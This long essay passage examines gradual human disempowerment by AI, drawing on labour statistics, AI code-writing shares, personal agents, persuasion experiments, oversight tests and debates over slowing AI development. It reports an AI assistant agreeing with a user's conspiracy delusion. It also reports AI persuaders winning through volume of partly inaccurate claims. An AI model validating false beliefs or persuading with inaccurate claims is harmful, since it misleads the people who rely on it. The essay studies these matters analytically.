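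These findings are compatible, because hiring depends partly on how many people leave. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 100 leave each year. It has to hire 100 people a year to stay the same size. If workers become nervous and only 70 leave, it needs only 70 new people, so hiring falls by 30% although no job has disappeared. This drop in hiring is bad for anyone looking for a first job, but it doesn't show that the firm can do without its staff.

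Canadian data point the other way. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), Statistics Canada analysed labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or made more people leave or lose their jobs. Between the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI might replace people. The larger drop was in the less exposed jobs, the reverse of what one would expect if AI were the main cause of the decline.

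Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding did fall, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many programmers then. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, also mentions American tariffs and large swings in immigration, which make the effect of AI hard to isolate.

In his story about the analysts, Drago predicted that a company would first stop hiring beginners and later dismiss most of its experienced staff. Something like the first step may be happening in the United States and France, though probably not only because of AI. There is no sign yet that companies are dismissing most of their experienced staff.

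### Why a lost job is not lost influence

About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Machines replaced most of them, but farmers still receive large subsidies, because they are well organised and thinly populated farming states have as many senators as California. Most of the people who left the land found work elsewhere, where other employers needed them. An occupation can therefore shrink enormously without its members, or the people who leave it, losing influence.

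Workers can also lose influence while keeping their jobs, because their influence depends on how much their employer would lose if they left. If a translator knows that her agency could replace her with AI next month, she is unlikely to strike or to refuse a job she finds objectionable, yet employment figures will not show any change. Irwin and Brown quote the economist Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, on the opposite situation, in which jobs are plentiful and workers can choose between several offers and demand better pay and conditions.

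Pay is a better sign than the number of jobs of whether workers are losing influence, because an employer who no longer needs people can offer them less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the change for young workers has so far been mostly in employment, not base pay. The young people firms still hire therefore seem to have kept some bargaining power, although base pay leaves out bonuses and usually adjusts slowly.

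The most worrying implication of the employment data is probably that fewer people may become experienced workers later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, but rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. So employers still want experience, but people can acquire it only by starting as beginners. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI is widespread, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026.

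Suppose a firm has 100 experienced engineers, four of whom retire each year, and it used to train four beginners a year to replace them. If it now trains only two, it will have 98 experienced engineers after a year, a drop hardly anybody would notice, but 70 after fifteen years. If it then wanted to do more of the work without AI, it would need years to train people. A fall in beginner hiring that looks harmless in unemployment figures could therefore be an early sign that decisions to hand work to AI will be hard to reverse.

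### AI that writes code

AI companies have gone furthest in handing their own work to AI. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

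The two companies may differ less than these numbers do, because they counted different things. Anthropic's figure is based on who wrote the code, and Google DeepMind's on whether a person was involved in the change. If an engineer tells an AI agent what to build, rejects its first attempt and accepts its second, AI has written all of the code under a person's direction. Google DeepMind also said that AI wrote most of its production code. People's influence depends much less on how many lines they type than on whether they decide what the code should do and can tell if it does something else.

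People could be writing as much code as they ever did even if AI writes a very high share of the total. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 would therefore have written only about 2% of her code herself.

The same figure is more worrying when it comes to code review. Suppose reading code carefully takes a tenth of the time it takes to write. An engineer who now produces 45 days' worth of code in a day would then need four and a half days to check it. This is only a rough guide, because engineers in 2024 did not spend all day writing code, but it suggests that people are reading selectively or leaving much of the checking to other AI systems. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing code line by line. It would be useful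 to know how many serious mistakes they catch.

Software companies are also unusual because their work is already digital, they can test results quickly, and their staff know AI better than most. Genre and Parpais analysed a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but mainly in support functions. These firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, so they are not planning to do without people soon.

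### Personal agents and the decisions people delegate

People have also begun to let AI act for them in private life. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in December. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects, without waiting for an instruction. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a rival agent, within a month and a half.

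That is fast, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many people use the agents regularly, what they use them for, or whether they have more or less control over their lives as a result. A man who finds websites hard to read may for the first time be able to choose his own electricity supplier, because his agent compares and explains the offers. Another user may let her agent renew every contract she has, and after two years no longer know what she pays for. Both have handed over the same task, but the first could still take it back in an afternoon because he understands his agent's decisions.

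*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line. It does not count a lost skill as disempowerment if people can still see the world accurately and act on their values. By this standard, someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill but no power. It treats deference the same way, since people often have good reasons to follow advice. This is sensible, but it leaves out what happens if the satellites fail. Kulveit and colleagues would care about the lost skill for that reason, even if nobody missed it for now.

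### Conversations that weaken people's judgement

Sharma and colleagues made the largest attempt so far to find disempowerment in how people use AI, analysing 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to believe something false, to make value judgements that are not really their own, or to act against their own values. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote the study, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

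Their example is a resident who has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her into putting economic needs first, although she cares more about nature. Or she might already have a view but be short of time, and send the council a letter written by the assistant that doesn't express it.

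An AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. The ratings mostly concern potential disempowerment, because a single conversation rarely shows a person's values or what they did afterwards. The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, such as when Claude agreed with a user that relatives and intelligence services were conspiring against them. Severe risks of this kind occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

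They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted a message Claude had written for them. They found false beliefs that had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and actions that users apparently did not stand by in 0.018%. Over 50 or 100 exchanges, some people had asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages and for how many hours to wait before sending them. The regrets users expressed included "it wasn't me".

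The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who often asks an AI for advice about their relationship.

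These rates could be too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice. They could also be too high. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a conversation that the human rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would count as agreement. If the model wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, which is most of the rate Sharma and colleagues found. The 8% rate for relationships is less sensitive to occasional mistakes, but it includes moderate cases, where it is harder to say that anything went wrong.

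The problem may be growing. Among conversations users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people sending feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average. This is awkward for companies that train their models on what users like, and it fits Jonas's view that people's contentment with a technology doesn't prove that it is good for them. But some users may simply have got the help they wanted, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer.

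The study also measures something different from influence over institutions. Sharma and colleagues count people as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values, even if nobody else takes any notice. The comfortable citizens whose votes change nothing could therefore count as fully empowered. Conversely, a few people might hold delusions while society as a whole kept firm control of its AI systems.

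Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two could be connected. Before AI competes with people on its own, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If the first group works faster but what it produces no longer reflects its members' values, more and more of the economy and culture will drift from what people care about, even though people are still involved everywhere. The resident's letter shows how this might affect politics. If thousands of residents send letters that AI has written and they have hardly read, the council learns less about what residents want, even though it gets more mail than ever. Nobody has yet measured how common this is.

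### AI as a persuader

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to gain influence over culture partly by changing what people think. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system that argued for the position. The chats usually lasted about 15 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

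| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | How much further AI moved it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Their coaching consisted of another eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them, during which they could see what it would have written in their place. The AI still did better, apparently because it wrote more. It sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage over the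 coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7p more and those who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had already found in two experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

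Most of the effect wore off. Among the 2,782 participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The participants had also agreed to take paid surveys and sit through a long conversation. A campaign would find it much harder to get fifteen minutes of a voter's attention.

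Hackenburg and colleagues think the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, because so little of the effect lasted. Small effects could add up, as Jonas thought the effects of technology do. If a chatbot that somebody used every day moved their opinion by one point every eight weeks, and nothing faded, their opinion would shift by more than six points in a year. A shift of that size among voters could reverse a close election. But if most of the effect faded within months, as it did in these experiments, opinion would settle close to where it started. An experiment lasting a year or two, with regular surveys, would help show which is more realistic.

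Someone who hears a good argument may make better decisions, so persuasion is not in itself a loss of influence. But in these experiments, the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and felt they had learned something about as often from either. A person might therefore become more confident without becoming better informed.

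The most important question the results raise may be who controls the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could go to those who can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions they argue for. They also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals.

AI persuaders could also remove a check on candidates, who have so far needed thousands of people to knock on doors and write to voters. If a candidate adopts a policy these volunteers find shameful, many of them will stay at home. AI systems that persuade better than canvassers would let her do without the volunteers, much as an automated army would let a ruler do without soldiers. They would then lose influence even if no voter believed anything false. So far, though, AI has outperformed canvassers only in text, and most canvassers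 work face to face.

### Whether people could take decisions back

None of these researchers tested whether people could take back what they had given to AI. The payroll studies counted workers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured how much AI contributes, and Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately.

Reversibility is hard to measure because the obvious figures are ambiguous. If officials in a benefits office overrule their AI system in only 2% of cases, the system may be right in the other 98%, or the officials may have stopped checking. The office could find out by secretly adding some wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials catch, as airports do when they send fake weapons through their scanners. It could also operate without AI for a few days each year and see how much of the work still gets done.

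Two invented offices show why the usual figures are not enough:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that AI drafts | 90% | 90% |
| Drafts that officials overrule | 2% | 2% |
| Planted errors that officials catch | 85 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Normal workload they can manage without AI | 70% | 15% |
| Time needed to restore full service without AI | 3 weeks | 2 years |
| What happens after several successful appeals | The office changes its rules | It corrects only those cases |

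The first two figures, which are the easiest to collect, are identical for both offices, even though people in Office A still steer, contest and revise what the office does, while people in Office B mostly sign off on it. An employment survey would not reveal this difference either, because both offices might have the same number of staff.

Such tests would work for a hospital, a bank or a city's water supply, but a whole society is harder to test because nobody can switch off a country's AI for a week. Researchers would have to rely on indirect signs, such as the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on labour, whether strikes still win concessions, and how long a newly elected government takes to change a policy that AI systems carry out. Each of these can change for other reasons. Strikes may fail because the economy is weak, for example, so a single bad year would mean little.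 If all these signs worsened over ten years in several countries, that would be strong evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If they stayed level while AI took over far more of the work, that would be good evidence against it.

A measure could also stop working once organisations had to meet it, which is the problem Christiano described. For example, officials who must overrule 5% of recommendations will overrule some good ones to reach the target. Surprise tests by outsiders would be harder to game than a self-reported overrule rate.

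These figures are useful mainly when compared with earlier ones. If the benefits office first tries to work without AI in 2035 and manages 15% of its normal load, nobody will know whether that is a recent collapse or the office had always been that dependent on AI. Running the first tests now would be fairly easy, since most offices still employ people who remember how to do the work.

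## Who is responsible when nothing has failed, and what could be done

Suppose the benefits office finds in 2035 that it can no longer work without AI, and claimants want to know who is to blame. The manager bought a system that made fewer mistakes than the staff. The officials accepted its drafts because the drafts were nearly always right, and the minister stopped paying for training that hardly anybody used. The company delivered what it promised. None of them wanted the office to depend on AI, and each had a good reason for what they did.

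People normally blame someone who meant to do harm or should have known better, and whose act made a difference. Here nobody meant any harm, every act was defensible, and no single act made much difference. Jonas thought earlier moral philosophers would have excused everyone involved, but he held that ignorance is no longer an "alibi" once the effects of technology accumulate.

Having made only a small contribution is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Suppose a country has 10,000 public offices and cannot return to human administration once 6,000 of them depend on AI (the figures are invented). A manager who doesn't know how many offices have already switched might estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that hers will be the 6,000th. If crossing that limit would cost the country 50 billion crowns, switching has an expected cost of 5 million crowns, which may be more than her office would save. But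 she would have to guess both the limit and the cost, and the other offices could still cross the limit even if hers didn't switch. Only someone who can set a rule for all the offices can reliably keep the number that depend on AI below 6,000.

Some people may still deserve blame. If the company's own tests showed that officials stop checking the drafts after a few months, and the company kept this from the minister, it was negligent. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse as researchers publish more warnings.

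### A duty without fault

Jonas separated responsibility from fault. Parents have to feed their baby even though they have done nothing wrong, because the baby depends on them and they can feed it. In a passage from 1976 that Rosół quotes, Jonas wrote that "power conjoined with reason carries responsibility with it." On this view, people can decide who should make the benefits office less dependent on AI without first working out who made it dependent. A government that took office in 2035 would have this duty even if its predecessors had made all the decisions.

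Jonas addressed his imperative to "public policy rather than private conduct", since only the actions of a whole society have effects on the scale he feared. But he also wrote that a person acts responsibly only if they take the cumulative effects of the act into account. Taken literally, that would make everyone who uses a chatbot answerable for the future of humanity. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if an individual's duty is mainly political. An official cannot keep the state independent of AI by working more slowly, but she can report that nobody checks the drafts any more and vote for a party that would pay for the checks.

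This still leaves open who should act for the public, since Jonas did not trust elected governments to do it. He asked what force could represent the future, but postponed the question because he thought philosophers first had to work out what that force should stand for. He also returned to the language of guilt, writing that by the time the unborn can complain, "we, the culprits" will be gone.

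### Who has power over AI

If responsibility follows power, some people bear far more of it than others. Someone who lets an AI agent renew her phone contract bears very little. The few companies that decide what the strongest systems can do and when to release them bear much more. Governments can overrule those companies. The US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, as Parekh (2026) recalls in the newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI*. Banks, hospitals and ministries also have power, because they decide whether people stay in charge of the work they give to AI. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, these decisions matter as much as the developers' do.

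AI companies often reply that competition leaves them no choice. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the dilemma that the two insurers faced. If competition left the companies no choice at all, nobody would be responsible for the result. Rosół makes this objection to everyone who calls technological progress inevitable, whether they welcome it or dread it.

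The events of 2026 support only part of the companies' reply. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause model training. Anthropic later delayed training a model and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not appear to panic.

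Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes another way a company can benefit from caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that when new employees chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company, but his account is plausible because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers.

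A company can therefore slow down for some weeks. It is unknown whether one could slow down for a year, because no leading company has tried. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. Only the first reason is about competition. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible, so its decision to continue is a judgement for which it is responsible.

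A company that cannot slow down alone can still support a rule that slows everyone down. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies have an incentive to resist some kinds of regulation to protect future profits. A company that resists such regulation can hardly claim that competition leaves it no choice, because it is helping to keep the competition going.

### Four kinds of remedy

Such companies lack Jonas's third-degree power, the joint ability to limit a technology that nobody can give up alone. Kulveit and colleagues list four groups of remedies that could contribute to this power.

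One option is to measure how much influence people still have. Governments could record AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. They could also track how complex laws have become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. These figures would make it harder for people to lose influence without noticing. But firms that fear regulation have a reason to understate AI's role, for instance by having an employee sign every decision. Publishing the figures could also speed up the loss of influence if investors came to see a high share of AI decisions as a sign of efficiency.

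Limits on AI would directly target the replacement of people. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, forbid AI systems to own assets, or tax AI revenue and use the money to subsidise human work. Drago's story about the analysts shows roughly how high such a tax would have to be. If an analyst costs $50,000 a year and an AI agent that does the same work costs $10,000, the tax has to be $40,000 to remove the firm's saving from replacing the analyst. If the agent's price falls to $1,000, the tax has to be $49,000. As AI gets cheaper, the firm therefore gains more by avoiding the tax, either by passing its agents off as ordinary software or by moving abroad.

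Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people will try to get around it. If only some countries accept limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. They therefore expect limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps" while people look for something more durable.

Other proposals would give people more explicit influence as institutions stop needing them. Legislatures could adopt faster and more representative procedures, and AI systems could be required to produce work that people can understand. Citizens could have AI delegates that argue for their interests as quickly as companies' systems argue against them. However, AI systems that people can understand may be less capable, which would give an advantage to firms that use systems people can't understand. A property company could also afford better delegates than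 its tenants could. Separate agents may also do badly as a group, as they did in experiments by Paliskara and colleagues. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would be enough by itself, since it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

The remaining proposal is research on how to align whole societies, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment". It addresses the deepest part of the problem, that institutions that no longer need people may stop serving them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a convincing picture of a society in which highly capable AI is everywhere and people still have meaningful influence. Competition threatens this research mainly because companies have strong reasons to pay for more capable AI and little reason to pay for research that benefits everybody. If researchers did find a good design, rival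 states and firms would still have to adopt it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes making institutions deliberately less efficient. Only a supermajority could change the budgets of bodies that work on long-term dangers. People would have to deliberate on some important decisions themselves, even if AI would decide better, because they lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it. Limits on companies' political speech and on flows of capital would make it harder to turn economic power into political power.

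A country that did all this might fall behind faster rivals, but some of these measures would reduce output very little. If the benefits office worked without AI on 5 of its 250 working days, it would lose at most 2% of a year's work, and its officials would stay in practice. States already pay soldiers to spend most of their careers training for a war that may never happen.

### What companies and their critics tried in 2026

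Most of the limits tried or proposed in 2026 responded to fears of takeover or misuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable version of the Hugging Face attack could be catastrophic. Amodei thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two and they spent it on alignment. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to Parekh, though the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed the idea two days earlier.

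On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

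In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the training run in January with better methods than it had in November.

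Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days. According to Lifland, a legal wait of that length would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, and a 14-day wait would postpone it by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Amodei hoped for one or two years. Waiting would slow researchers only a little because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Since both estimates come from one model, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

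Microsoft took a different approach in September, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time, but it plans to use a revised version from 2027.

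In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit organisations sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

| Measure | What it would change | Whom it binds | System or structure |
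|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | When one model is ready | Anthropic | System |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | How soon new models help build others | Anthropic | Mostly system |
| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | The same | All leading companies under the law | Structure |
| Microsoft's draft code | How its models behave | Microsoft | System |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Whether companies may build stronger models | Five companies | Structure |

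Microsoft's code could help prevent a takeover. It would do less about dependence, because a model's acceptance of being shut down is little help if shutting it down would leave a town without water. Customers might also prefer a rival's model that finishes more tasks.

The lawsuit would bind five competitors at once, so none would fall behind the others by obeying, although Chinese developers could carry on. The difficulty about blame also applies here, because the organisations have to show that particular companies are breaking the law. If the harm comes from millions of lawful decisions to use AI, a court may find nothing to forbid.

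Critics wanted a much greater slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver should stop, but that Amodei was proposing only to slow down to 50. After the November announcement, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland thinks learning to build superintelligent AI safely will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so he would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

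Any agreement would need a way to check that companies keep to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier, temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic has said a global pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees is useful because it would help outsiders check this, though it binds only one company so far.

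Amodei and his critics agree that voluntary steps are not enough, so the question returns to public policy. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. That could change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although the White House may resist.

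Even a strict law of the kind Amodei proposes would restrain only the companies that develop AI. The firms and ministries that use it would still save money by replacing their staff. A ministry that gets a better model five months later will probably replace the same officials five months later, unless somebody uses the delay to change its reasons for doing so. The video game performers' contract is a much smaller achievement, but it does change an employer's reasons, because it lets the performers withhold their digital replicas during a strike.

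### When the remedy is itself a danger

A government strong enough to restrain every AI company and every employer might also be strong enough to ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state hands out the wealth AI produces, it gains economic leverage over the people who receive it. If it also protects them from manipulative AI by deciding what others may publish, it gains power over how they understand the world.

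Jonas was prepared to consider very strong governments. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014, *Cosmos and History*) examines the political chapters of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in which Jonas assumed that humanity was heading for a universal catastrophe and asked what kind of government could make people consume less. He doubted that people who lived well would give anything up voluntarily. He thought a Marxist state, once it had abandoned its utopian hopes, might be better at inspiring sacrifice than a liberal, capitalist one, and he discussed the possible need for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights".

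Jonas also thought politicians might have to deceive the public by presenting a policy based on fear as one based on hope. He compared this to the "noble lie" in Plato's *Republic*, a myth that rulers tell citizens to make them loyal to the city. "If the truth is too hard to bear," he wrote, "then the good lie must do service." But he wondered whether this underestimated people, and wrote that the "better hope" was that the grim truth might inspire the many as well as the few.

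These passages led to the charge of eco-authoritarianism, the view that only an undemocratic government can protect the environment. Dinneen reports that the political theorist Kerry Whiteside argues that if most people find the science hard to understand and will not limit themselves, Jonas's reasoning leads to rule by those who do understand it. Whiteside also accuses Jonas of comparing real democracies with an idealised communism. Another critic, Marianna Gensabella Furnari, calls the noble lie self-contradictory because it uses coercion to produce a responsibility that ought to come from freedom.

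Dinneen replies that the passages are an exercise in the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes tyranny so that people will limit themselves while they still can and never need a tyrant. Dinneen points out that Jonas did discuss the practical difficulties of real communist states, and that he credited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* with serving as a similar warning.

This defence is only partly convincing. Jonas did prefer freedom, but he wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which accepts compulsion as a last resort. Dinneen accepts this too, and doubts that a tyranny of the kind Jonas described has ever existed. And if Jonas exaggerated his support for tyranny to frighten people into acting, readers may reasonably wonder which of his other warnings he exaggerated.

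Whatever Jonas meant, a benign tyranny is a much worse remedy for gradual disempowerment than for pollution. A tyrant could in principle clean up a river, but he cannot protect people's influence over the state, because tyranny takes that influence away. He would also have less reason to stay benign if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials. A noble lie would fail in the same way, since people cannot contest a policy if they don't know what it is.

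The warning Dinneen finds in Jonas applies to AI, because the longer people wait to set limits, the harsher those limits may have to be. The strongest models now need large data centres, which inspectors can find and visit. If equally dangerous models could one day run on home computers, a government that wanted to control them might have to watch what people did at home.

Strict limits do not always require an authoritarian government. The Montreal Protocol restricted an industry in every country without turning any government into a tyranny, and governments could change its terms. For AI, Amodei would let the government block dangerous models, but only through a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but he expects its judgements to be disputed because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

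The remedies also differ in how much power they give the authorities. Requiring public offices to practise working without AI gives them hardly any. An international limit on computing power would give them a great deal, because inspectors would need access to every large data centre. Such a limit would be safe only if courts and parliaments could still overrule the inspectors.
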